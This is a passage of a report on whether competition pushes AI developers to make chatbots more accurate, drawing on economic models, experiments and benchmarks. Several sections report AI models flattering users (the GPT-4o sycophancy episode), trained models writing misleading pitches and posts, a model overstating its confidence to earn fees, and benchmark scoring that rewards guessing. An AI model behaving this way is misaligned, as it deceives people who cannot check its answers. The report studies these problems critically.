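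Klein and Leffler argue that new firms cannot compete the extra profit away by cutting prices, because sensible buyers know that a firm with a thin margin has a strong incentive to cheat and would refuse its cheaper offer. Rivals instead compete by spending money on things that would lose their value if customers left, such as advertising, expensive shopfronts or specialised equipment. This spending works like a deposit that the firm forfeits if buyers catch it cheating. The cost of training a large AI model may work the same way, because a developer cannot recover the money by closing down, although one in trouble could still sell or license the model.

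This answer relies on buyers who understand what a suspiciously good offer means. Armstrong and Chen's inattentive buyers don't, and go straight to the cheapest seller. The answer also relies on the firm having a future. Klein and Leffler note that if everyone knows when a firm will stop trading, no premium is high enough to prevent cheating. The firm will cheat in its last period, buyers who foresee this will not pay extra in the period before, and so on back to the start. Uncertainty about the date solves the problem in theory. In practice, an AI start-up running out of money has little future profit to protect, and a developer that replaces its model every few months can blame past errors on the old one.

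### When more sellers create trust

The number of sellers can also help buyers. *Competition with Imperfectly Observed Offers* (Wolitzky, 2026), an MIT working paper, studies sellers who all charge the same fixed price and choose the quality of their products. Better products cost more per unit to make. Buyers see a noisy signal of each product's quality, for instance from a short trial, and buy either the product with the best signal or nothing.

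If the signals of quality are too noisy, nobody buys, however many sellers there are. If the signals are informative or there are many sellers, everyone buys, and each additional seller raises quality. In between, sellers provide just enough quality to make the product worth its price, and buyers insist on a strong signal before they buy. Adding sellers in this range doesn't raise quality, but it makes buyers more willing to buy. A seller that lowers its quality is less likely to produce the best signal when it has more rivals, so buyers can accept a weaker signal without giving sellers a reason to lower quality. Wolitzky calls this the trust effect.

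Two conditions mark out the range. Let χ be the marginal cost of quality divided by the profit on a sale, both at the lowest quality that buyers would accept. Let *L*₊ measure how strongly the likelihood of the highest possible signal responds to a small improvement in quality, and let *L*₋ be the average of the same measure for the best signal among *n* sellers. The trust effect occurs when

*L*₊ > χ ≥ *L*₋.

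*L*₋ rises with the number of sellers, so once enough new sellers enter, the market will leave this range and quality will start to improve.

Suppose, for example, that a product either works or fails, and that buyers want at least an even chance that it works. Signals run from 0 to 1. The likelihood of a signal rises linearly from zero at 0 for products that work, and falls linearly to zero at 1 for products that fail. Then *L*₊ is 2 and *L*₋ is 2(*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1). If χ is 1.5, a buyer buys 25% of the time with one seller, 46% with two, 76% with four, and always with seven. The chance that the product works is one half in all these cases, and starts to improve only with an eighth seller.

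The fixed-price assumption fits free chatbots better than Armstrong and Chen's price competition does. If AI markets are in the middle range, people will have good reason to use chatbots more as new ones appear, even though the answers are no more accurate than before. Growing use would then be poor evidence of growing accuracy. Users also may not get any signal of accuracy. On credence questions, a short trial mostly reveals how fluent an answer is, which would put those questions in the range where the signal is too noisy to discipline sellers. Buyers in the model recognise this and stay away, but real users may not.

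The result also depends on better quality raising the cost of each unit. Letting a model compute for longer before it answers does this. Paying experts to write test questions and correct training data is instead a fixed cost, which is the same however many customers a developer has. Wolitzky warns that fixed costs work against the trust effect, because with more sellers, each has fewer customers to spread them over. If better quality always requires a higher fixed cost, quality falls towards zero as the number of active sellers grows without limit.

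*Metasearch and market concentration* (Foucart, 2020) finds a related problem among firms that give advice, such as travel websites that search for the best deal. Every adviser has to search, but only the one whose recommendation the customer follows gets paid. If a fixed share of customers never compare advisers, having more advisers leads each of them to search less carefully. If customers instead choose whether to compare, having more advisers makes comparing more worthwhile, so more people do it and each adviser ends up searching at least as carefully as before. Which case fits chatbots depends on why people don't compare. In the quiz experiment by Yazan and colleagues, checking seemed to be largely a matter of habit, which points towards the first, less favourable case.

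### A laboratory market

These models differ on how more competition affects quality, and data from real markets rarely isolate its effect. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, ran an experiment with and without competition. The 936 students who took part played for money in groups of four sellers and four customers over 16 rounds.

Each customer had a problem that was equally likely to be minor or serious, and only the seller knew which. A cheap treatment cost the seller 2 and solved minor problems, and an expensive one cost 6 and solved both kinds. A solved problem was worth 10 to the customer and an unsolved one nothing. Sellers first posted a price for each treatment. Anyone who didn't trade received 1.6. Customers learned after each round what they had earned, so they knew if the treatment had failed. A customer whose problem was solved could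 not tell whether the cheap treatment would have been enough.

Dulleck and colleagues varied four conditions independently, which made 16 versions of the market. Under *liability*, a seller had to provide a treatment that solved the problem. Under *verifiability*, a seller could charge only for the treatment provided. With *reputation*, customers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before. With *competition*, customers could choose among all four sellers after seeing their prices. Without it, the computer paired each customer with one seller. Efficiency is the group's gain over not trading, as a share of the largest possible gain. The table gives results without reputation, first without competition and then with it.

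| Rules for sellers | Customers who traded | Average price paid | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither rule | 45% → 73% | 7.08 → 5.35 | 0.18 → 0.13 |
| Verifiability only | 50% → 88% | 6.44 → 5.19 | 0.16 → 0.34 |
| Liability only | 82% → 99% | 7.77 → 5.42 | 0.84 → 0.92 |
| Both rules | 82% → 98% | 7.46 → 5.44 | 0.81 → 0.88 |

Competition lowered prices and increased trade under every set of rules, but it did not improve efficiency where sellers were free to cheat. Many more customers bought in those markets, but sellers gave the cheap treatment to 73% of those with serious problems, compared with 53% without competition (a difference that was not statistically significant). Customers there earned an average of 1.21 per round, less than the 1.6 they would have earned by staying out of the market. Liability raised efficiency from below 0.2 to above 0.8 even without competition, and adding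 competition made no significant difference.

Competition significantly improved efficiency only with verifiability and without liability, and even then two thirds of the possible gains were lost. For AI, verifiability would mean a customer could confirm which model produced an answer or how much computing went into it. That would stop a developer from charging for a better model than it ran, but would not ensure the answer was right.

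Reputation helped less than Klein and Leffler's theory might suggest. In the market with neither rule, efficiency was only 0.14 even when customers could recognise sellers and choose among them. Customers knew when a treatment had failed and could avoid that seller, but they could not warn anyone else. Dulleck and colleagues contrast this with earlier experiments on experience goods by Huck, Lünser and Tyran. In those experiments, buyers always found out about bad quality, and reputation and competition both had large effects.

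Unlike AI developers, the student sellers knew exactly what each customer needed. With neither rule and no competition, more than a quarter of sellers gave the right treatment in all 16 rounds, even though cheating would have earned them more. A company under pressure from investors may be less scrupulous. In one respect, conditions were more favorable to competition in the experiment than in the market for AI advice, because customers learned straight away when a treatment had failed. The liability was also stricter than anything a court could impose, since the software prevented sellers from providing too little.

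### Conditions for competition to replace checking

Competition has the best chance of replacing user checking in markets like that for coding assistants, where many customers are companies that notice when code fails and can compare products on their own work. Hobbyists benefit from the companies' scrutiny if the developer sells them the same model. The developer must also earn enough from each customer to care about losing them, and expect to be in business long enough for its reputation to matter. If it earns a profit of 8 per customer and lowering accuracy would save it 2 on each customer who stays, the prospect of losing a fifth of its customers is enough to deter it. A price war that cut the profit to 0.5 would raise that share to four fifths.

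Questions about Guardian's Allowance meet almost none of these conditions. Carers can't judge the answers, and the programmers who use the same chatbot won't leave over errors they never see. The developer would therefore lose no profit by skimping on these answers, even if it earned a lot from every carer. Competition could still help if a buyer could judge the answers for the carers. A welfare charity could do this by testing several chatbots and telling its thousands of clients which one to use, provided that developers couldn't recognise its test questions and take special care over them.

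## What AI companies gain from being more accurate

Companies that build AI into their own products are the buyers most likely to pay attention to accuracy, because they ask enough questions to make testing worthwhile. Suppose each wrong answer costs a buyer $5, and a $10,000 test would identify a model that is wrong 2% of the time instead of 3%. Switching to that model would save $50,000 a year for a company that needs a million answers a year, but only $25 for a person who asks 500 questions a year.

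In *Why serious AI builders are skipping third-party evals*, an opinion piece for the technology site TechRadar, Wang (2026) presents in-house testing as a new source of competitive advantage. A company that takes this view has a reason to keep its results private. If it does, its tests can help the public only by changing what developers sell.

### Signs that customers pay for accuracy

Some customers seem to pay more for better models. *State of AI* (2026) analyses 100 trillion tokens (fragments of text that models read and write) of traffic through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models from many companies. Some expensive models were used heavily, and lower prices were only weakly associated with more use. The study concludes that businesses with critical tasks will pay a high price, while hobbyists prefer cheaper models. But customers may also pay extra for other qualities, such as stability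 and the ability to do harder tasks, and the study doesn't separate accuracy from these.

Customers can also switch easily. *Demand for LLMs* (2025), an earlier study of OpenRouter, found that customers adopt new models quickly and that some use several providers. But Anthropic's Sonnet models seemed to compete with one another and not with other models. A developer that releases a more accurate model may therefore mostly draw customers from its own older models, which is worth less than winning a rival's customers. According to the study, people who deal directly with a company such as OpenAI may also behave differently from OpenRouter's customers.

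Developers evidently expect some customers to care about accuracy, because they advertise it. In August 2026, OpenAI promised paying subscribers a model that was "more reliable with facts" and gave more focused answers (*Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, 2026). Van Weelie (2026) reports in *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna* that, by OpenAI's own measurement, responses with at least one factual error were about 68% less common than with an earlier model, GPT-5.5 Instant.

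That figure is hard to interpret because OpenAI had also tuned the model to give shorter answers. Suppose that 1% of a model's factual statements are wrong. An answer with 20 statements has an 18% chance of containing an error, and an answer with eight has just under an 8% chance. Shortening the answers from 20 statements to eight would make answers with errors 58% less common, even though each statement was as likely to be wrong as before. OpenAI may well have made the statements more accurate too, but customers can't tell from the 68% how much of the improvement came from greater accuracy.

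### Whether the public gets the same model

At OpenAI, whether individuals get the same model as businesses depends on their plan. The August update to GPT-5.6 Sol was for subscribers, while free users got a different model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The company kept this division when it brought GPT-6 to ChatGPT in October. According to News Wire's *OpenAI brings GPT-6 to free ChatGPT users in New Zealand* (2026), businesses and individuals on the Plus and Pro plans get GPT-6 Sol, while those on the free or Go plans get GPT-6 Luna.

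A company that complains about errors in Sol may help an individual subscriber, which would be a search externality. A carer who asks Luna about Guardian's Allowance will benefit only if the correction carries over to Luna. Some corrections probably will carry over if the two models share training data and methods.

OpenAI had earlier tried to give free users more access to its stronger models. GPT-5, released in August 2025, included a router, software that sent harder questions to a "reasoning" model, which works through a problem before answering. The Decoder reports that the router raised the use of reasoning models from less than 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. In December 2025 OpenAI removed the router for free and Go users. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* describes the change as a bet that people wouldn't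 notice.

Cost was probably one reason, since reasoning models are more expensive to run. But according to The Decoder's unnamed source, the router had also reduced ChatGPT's daily users, because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. OpenAI said that free and Go users preferred the ordinary chat. They could still select a reasoning model by hand, and Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router. If the source is right, giving better answers reduced OpenAI's daily users as well as raising its costs. In the inspection game, this would raise *e*, the amount a developer saves by skimping.

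### The over-agreeable GPT-4o update

Dan Klein, a Berkeley computer scientist interviewed by Axios, argues that developers optimise their systems for speed, user satisfaction, helpfulness and task completion, and that none of these is the same as truth. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, illustrates the risk. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to tell users what they want to hear *sycophancy*.

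OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made its model more sycophantic. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, which scores a model's responses and adjusts the model to produce more responses like those that score well. For this update, the company added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the score. It believes that this and other changes weakened the part of the score that had limited sycophancy.

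Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving a small group of users the new version while the others kept the old one. The group liked it. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, citing four employees, reports that they were also more likely to return to it daily. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and went by the users' reactions. It completed the release on Friday 25 April, recognised the problem by Sunday and began to restore the old version on Monday. OpenAI's first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

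The quick reversal shows that a developer will sometimes withdraw a product that users liked in tests. But sycophancy can show up in almost any conversation, so OpenAI needed only a weekend to notice it. A small fall in the accuracy of answers about benefits or drug doses would be much harder to spot. OpenAI also disclosed that it had used its tests for hallucinations (made-up facts) more to track progress than to decide whether to release a model. It promised that such problems could block future releases.

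Users kept pressing for a friendlier chatbot. After GPT-5 replaced the older models in August 2025, *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) reported complaints from people who had treated their favourite models as therapists or friends. The Decoder, drawing on the New York Times, reports that in October ChatGPT's product head declared a "Code Orange" over competition. OpenAI wanted 5% more daily users by year's end, and it brought back a warmer tone.

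These complaints may have come from a small minority. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day, according to Fortune (2026), and the company went ahead despite their protests. A warm answer can also be accurate. Still, the episode shows that OpenAI treated tone as a way to win daily users, and a developer with that aim may put effort into tone that it could have put into accuracy.

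### Experiments on flattery

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether people prefer an AI that takes their side. They first collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Other readers had judged every writer to be in the wrong, but eleven AI models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

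The researchers then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in such a quarrel and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot set up either to take their side or to disapprove.

Across the experiments, participants rated the quality of the approving replies about 9% to 15% higher. After the live chat, those who had talked to the approving chatbot rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher. They were also more convinced that they had been right and less willing to make amends. They trusted the chatbot's capability and reliability about 8% more, so flattery seems to have made it look more competent.

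These results probably overstate what a developer gains by flattering people. Each experiment compared the flattering AI with one that disapproved of the participant, and a neutral AI might have been more popular than the disapproving one. The 13% is a difference in average ratings on a seven-point scale, and the difference in visits could be much smaller or larger. The experiments also concerned personal quarrels, which have no agreed answer to look up. Someone who asks when a train leaves has little use for approval, but someone who asks a chatbot to confirm a mistaken belief about a medicine might prefer a chatbot that agrees.

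### Training models to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, examined what happens to accuracy when developers train models on an audience's choices. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They wrote two versions of each, and 20 simulated people chose between them. GPT-4o-mini, another AI model, played these people from short character profiles.

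El and Zou then trained each model on the versions that the majority preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They tested the trained models on 1,024 new items per task and used GPT-4o to look for claims that misrepresented the source material. The table shows the results of the second method. A model no better than its untrained version would win 50% of the time.

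| Task | Model | Wins against untrained version | False or misleading messages, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% |

In five of the six rows, the trained model misled people more often, despite instructions to be truthful. One sales pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. A post about a bombing raised the number of deaths from at least 78 to 80.

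Most of the increases are small in absolute terms. The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is an increase from 1.66% to 4.79% in Qwen's posts. Llama's posts became more accurate and won more often, so pleasing an audience doesn't always require false claims. Training on randomly chosen messages would help show how much of the change came from the audience's preferences and how much from the extra training.

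El and Zou also tested whether real people had the same preferences as the simulated audience. In 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), participants said that the trained Llama model's product description would make them more likely to buy. This doesn't show that they were responding to the false details. The study was about advertising and persuasion, where the writer wants something from the reader, so its results may not apply to a chatbot that answers questions, although a chatbot that learns from its users' ratings also learns from people who seldom check the facts.

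### When misstating confidence pays

A chatbot could also gain by sounding surer than it should. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) analyses an AI that earns a fee whenever a user gives it a task, even if it fails. For each task, the AI has either a high or a low chance of success and knows which. It reports high or low confidence, and the user then delegates the task or does it herself. She sees how well the AI performs only if she delegates. She is unsure how able the AI is, and whether it always reports honestly or says whatever earns the most fees.

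Suppose a finished task is worth 10 to the user, doing it herself takes effort worth 4, and the AI's fee is 1. She gains 6 if she does the task herself. If she delegates it, she gains on average 10 times the AI's chance of success, minus 1. She should therefore delegate if she believes this chance is above 70%.

An AI that bluffs about a hard task earns the fee now but may lose the next one. Suppose it succeeds at hard tasks 20% of the time, and a single failure ends the user's trust. If the next fee is worth as much to it as the present one, a bluff gains one fee and loses 0.8 of a fee on average, so the AI bluffs about every hard task. It bluffs less often only if the next fee is worth more than 1.25 times the present one, and even then it still bluffs sometimes.

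If the AI's reputation is good enough to survive a failure, it bluffs about every hard task, no matter how much it values future fees, because the user trusts it enough to blame the failure on bad luck. Complete honesty can't be sustained either. If the user expected every report to be truthful, she would excuse every failure, and the AI would lose nothing by bluffing. Unlike the customers in Klein and Leffler's theory, she can't tell cheating from an honest mistake, so a good reputation can protect a developer that exaggerates.

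Arghal and colleagues then gave a language model the AI's role and told it the true chance of success for each task. The model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks that it would probably fail. They calculated that a user who believed these reports would lose 68% of what she could have gained from an honest AI. About 71% of that loss would remain even if she knew how often the AI overstated its chances, because she still could not tell from its reports which tasks to delegate.

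In a second experiment, the model estimated its chances of answering multiple-choice maths questions correctly. When the researchers simply asked for its confidence, it averaged 82%, but only 73% of its answers were right. That gap doubled when the model played for fees. Of the answers it gave with at least 90% confidence, 87% were right outside the game but only 74% within it.

These experiments instructed the model to play a game in which it earned fees. A commercial chatbot normally gets no such instructions, so it would have to learn to bluff in training, for example from users who give higher ratings to confident answers. The theory also leaves out rival AIs. A more candid competitor could win customers from an AI that bluffs, but only if those customers found out which answers were wrong. On credence questions they often wouldn't, so bluffing would carry little risk of losing them.

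### How developers and their business customers share the incentive

Many people use AI through another company's product, such as a travel agency's chatbot. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies one AI developer that supplies several competing firms of this kind. It analyzes the costs of safety accidents, such as toxic replies or unqualified legal advice, so it applies to accuracy only where a wrong answer costs the firm money, for instance through a damaged reputation or a fine.

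The developer first chooses how much safety training to do and then bargains with each firm over the fee. The firms can add their own training before they compete for customers. The developer bears no direct cost from an accident, but it can charge more for a safer model.

The developer may still invest too little in accuracy, because it receives only part of the benefit. Suppose extra training would cost it 100 and save each of ten firms 15. The firms would save 150 in total, but if the developer could recover only half of that in higher fees, it would get 75 and decide against the training. The firms would be better off if they jointly paid it more, but each one bargains separately.

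Competition generally leads firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because an agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. This may still be less than the public needs, since Tsoy's main measure of welfare doesn't directly count the harm that accidents do to consumers.

Adding competitors can lower or raise total safety effort, depending on how many firms there are. When there are few, each new competitor reduces the others' sales and therefore their return on training, so total effort can fall. When there are many, the developer has more to gain from training that benefits all of them, and total effort rises.

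Effort also depends on how much of the harm the firms bear. In one version of Tsoy's formula, the amount of training firms want is proportional to the square root of the costs that training could reduce. If we apply this to accuracy, firms that bore only a quarter of the cost of their chatbots' errors would want half as much training as if they bore all of it. They would want none if customers never noticed the errors and no regulator fined them.

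### Telling accuracy from the appearance of accuracy

A chatbot's popularity is poor evidence that customers reward accuracy. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms*, draws on a survey for British publishers in which some users stopped at the AI's answer because it seemed sufficient. Such users could be as happy with a plausible mistake as with a correct answer. Public leaderboards that rank models by users' votes have the same weakness.

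A developer could run an A/B test to measure how much accuracy helps it keep users. Two groups would get answers of the same length, speed and tone from models with different error rates, and the developer would compare how many users in each group were still using the product months later. A second test would give both groups the same facts, but with more confident wording for one group. If confident wording kept more users than a lower error rate did, the developer would have more reason to work on wording than on accuracy.

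Outsiders can rarely run such tests, but they can compare errors that users notice with errors that stay hidden. If developers compete on accuracy, their chatbots should become more reliable about welfare rules as well as code. They should also become less likely to say that a closed shop is open, and less likely to say that an open shop is closed, an error that shoppers may never discover because they stay at home. If developers compete on appearing accurate, they will mostly reduce the errors that annoy customers, and an average error rate could hide the difference.

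Chatbots can also be compared on how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. About 90% of the answers that a chatbot gives with 90% confidence should be right. A developer that competes on accuracy has a reason to let its chatbot admit doubt, even if some users then go to a rival that sounds surer. Sales after a published test would also help show whether accuracy wins customers. If a trustworthy test found one chatbot much worse than its rivals on welfare rules, and welfare advisers then moved to other chatbots that were no faster, cheaper or friendlier, accuracy would be the most likely reason.

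## What a benchmark score says about accuracy

A person who would save $25 a year by switching to a more accurate chatbot won't pay $10,000 for a test that identifies it. But if someone else pays for the test and publishes the result, a million such people can use it to save a total of $25 million a year. A *benchmark* is a test of this kind, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare AI systems.

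A benchmark can also reveal differences too small for any one user to notice. Suppose one chatbot gets 2% of answers wrong and another gets 3% wrong. A user who checked 500 answers from each would find about 10 errors from one and 15 from the other, a gap that chance could easily produce. On a benchmark of 3,000 questions, the counts would be about 60 and 90, and chance would rarely produce a gap that large. So if a developer skimped on every subject, a large benchmark could raise the chance of detection, *d*, from 2% with users' own checks to nearly 100%. Skimping saves 2 in the inspection game, so a loss of just over 2 would then be enough to deter it.

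For independent evaluation to replace users' checking, a benchmark's questions must resemble the ones people ask, the marking must be correct, and the scoring rule must score a wrong answer lower than "I don't know". Buyers or developers must also care about the score.

No finite set of questions covers everything people ask. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2022) compares tests of "general" ability to a Sesame Street book's museum, which claims to contain everything in the world but has a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. A high score in physics is weak evidence that an AI will answer questions about Guardian's Allowance accurately. Choosing the questions may be the hardest part. *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* (Lambert, 2026) argues that developers know much more about raising a score than about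 which scores are worth raising.

Developers care about benchmark scores. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that researchers largely justify a new method by showing that it beats the best existing result on a benchmark. According to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*, AI companies cite benchmarks in their marketing, and developers and business buyers closely watch the rankings of Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking organisation. A benchmark could therefore influence developers even if most chatbot users never look at one.

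### Why right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing

Many benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so an unsure model can only gain by guessing. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 out of 100 questions and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it guesses, it will get about 70 right and 30 wrong.

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Score if it admits doubt | Score if it guesses |
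|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 70 |
| 1 | 60 | 40 |
| 3 | 60 | −20 |

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this kind of marking is one reason why models still state falsehoods with confidence. They also give a rule for setting the penalty. If a wrong answer loses *k* points and the model has a chance *p* of being right, answering earns *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) on average. That is more than zero only if *p* is above *k*/(1 + *k*). So if the model should answer only when it is more than *t* confident, the penalty should be

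*k* = *t*/(1 − *t*).

A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point, 75% requires 3 points and 90% requires 9.

*Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's own article about the research, shows that a scoring rule can hide a large difference in error rates. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the older model o4-mini answered almost everything, and got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of the questions, and got 22% right and 26% wrong. If only right answers count, o4-mini scores two percentage points higher despite making almost three times as many errors. Deducting a twentieth of the credit for a right answer for each error would reverse the order.

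Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine marked answers only as right or wrong. On the tenth, an AI model rated responses from 1 to 10, but its instructions might still have led it to rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained made-up facts. The researchers conclude that adding more hallucination tests isn't enough while the best-known benchmarks continue to reward guessing, and they want the scoring of those benchmarks changed.

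Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, and developers have an interest in blaming the tests. Companies don't have to train their models to guess, and OpenAI released a model that guessed less and scored slightly lower. But a developer that does this may fall in the rankings. When a benchmark doesn't penalize wrong answers, competition for first place gives developers a reason to train their models to guess.

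No single penalty for wrong answers suits everyone. Someone settling an argument about a film may want the chatbot's best guess, while a carer deciding whether to claim an allowance may want an answer only if it is at least 90% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose that each question should state how confident the model must be to answer. An evaluator could then ask the same questions at several thresholds and see whether the model answers fewer of them and makes fewer errors as the threshold rises. Their scheme still treats all errors as equally bad, so a wrong date in a biography would count as much as a wrong dose of labetalol.

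### A benchmark that penalises errors

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark from Artificial Analysis that takes away a point for each wrong answer. An AI agent wrote its 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer from memory and are told that it is better to decline than to be wrong. Another AI model marks the answers. For example, on a question about the heating value of coal coke, where the correct answer is 24.8, it should mark 25 as partly correct and 28 as wrong.

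The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100. Partly correct answers and refusals count as zero. At launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and a model that refused every question would have come fourth. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the most right answers, 39% each. But GPT-5 got about half of all questions wrong, for a net score of about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus got only 36% right but came first, with a net score of 4.8.

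Scores have since risen considerably. In early November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The new version dropped questions that had become too easy, so the scores understate the improvement. This doesn't show that the penalty caused the improvement, since models got better at most things that year.

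The penalty still changes which model comes first. Fable 5.1 had the most right answers, 68%, and its net score implies that it got about 22% wrong. The published figures for Gemini 4 Carbon imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Gemini is the better choice for anyone who loses more than about half as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one. Fable is better for people who can easily spot and discard a wrong answer, as programmers often can. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that by 17 November a newer version, Claude Fable 5.2, had the most right answers, with GPT-6.2 Astra second.

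Artificial Analysis also publishes a *hallucination rate*. This is the share of wrong answers among all of a model's responses that weren't fully correct, which also include partly correct answers and refusals. The lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' results fell from 17% in April 2026 to 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon, in November. This figure can also mislead on its own, because a model that refused every question would have a rate of zero.

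Kalai and colleagues wanted penalties in the main scoreboards, and this has partly happened. In the Intelligence Index, the overall ranking that Artificial Analysis publishes, the share of right answers on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% and avoiding hallucination for 5%. If the model that knows 60 answers out of 100 took this test and declined the other 40 questions, it would get 6 points for right answers and 5 for avoiding hallucination, 11 in total. If it guessed, it would get 7 for right answers and none for avoiding hallucination, because it would answer the other 30 questions wrongly instead of declining them. But another 10% of the index comes from HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard questions that gives credit only for correct answers, so guessing still helps there.

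### One right answer or right every time

A benchmark score based on one attempt at each question doesn't show whether a model would get the same questions right again. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google DeepMind, tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people would find easy. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four closely related versions.

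The top five models got 96% to 98% of single tries right. When a model had to succeed every time, across repeated tries and all the versions in a family, the five averaged 85.8%. The best reached 92.4%, and Rojas points out in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (2026) that it wasn't a Google model. All five scored 100% when one success within a family was enough, so they evidently could do the tasks, but not reliably.

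Small error rates add up quickly over repeated tries. If each try independently has a 98% chance of success, the chance of four successes in a row is 0.98⁴, or 92%, and the chance of twenty is 0.98²⁰, or 67%. At that rate, an AI agent that had to get twenty steps right to complete a task would fail about a third of the time. To complete 95% of such tasks, it would need to get about 99.7% of the steps right.

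Errors aren't always independent, however. Suppose two chatbots each get 98% of single tries right, but one always fails the same 2% of questions while the other slips at random on 2% of tries. If a chatbot has to answer a question correctly four times in a row to pass, the one with fixed errors still scores 98% and the one with random errors scores about 92%. But fixed errors can do more harm to the people who ask the affected questions. If five thousand carers ask about an allowance and the chatbot always gets that question wrong, all of them get a wrong answer. Random slips would mislead about a hundred of them, and a carer who asked again would probably get a different answer and notice the problem. A good consistency score therefore doesn't rule out fixed errors, which users are least likely to discover.

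The results of Humanity's First Exam probably exaggerate how often models fail easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries and such a failure would look absurd. In addition, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which matters little to someone who types a question about benefits.

Even so, developers gain more from removing the last few errors when a test counts only consistent success. An improvement from 98% to 99% on single tries raises the chance of twenty successes in a row from 67% to 82%. Most of the tests in Artificial Analysis' index count single tries. One test it reports separately, the data analysis test AA-AnalystAgent, gives a model credit for a task only if it succeeds in all five attempts.

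### A score belongs to a model and its harness

A benchmark tests a model together with its *harness*, meaning the software, instructions and tools around it. The harness determines, for instance, whether the model can search the web and how much of its earlier work is still available to it. The same model can score very differently in different harnesses.

One example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. It measures how efficiently a model learns to play compared with people, not factual accuracy. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for one model in two harnesses. The standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

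| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did far better in the Provider Adapter with no reasoning effort than in the standard harness at maximum effort. Its best result also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

Which score is fairer depends on what the reader wants to know. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models under identical conditions, and the Provider Adapter to find out what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. It now publishes both scores. OpenAI had pressed for tests with developers' own features in July, after an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 13.3% on the public games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model reached 38.3% when the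 company retained its reasoning and condensed its history, as it does in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. A developer obviously prefers the harness that gives it a higher score, but it is reasonable to argue that a test should use the settings customers get.

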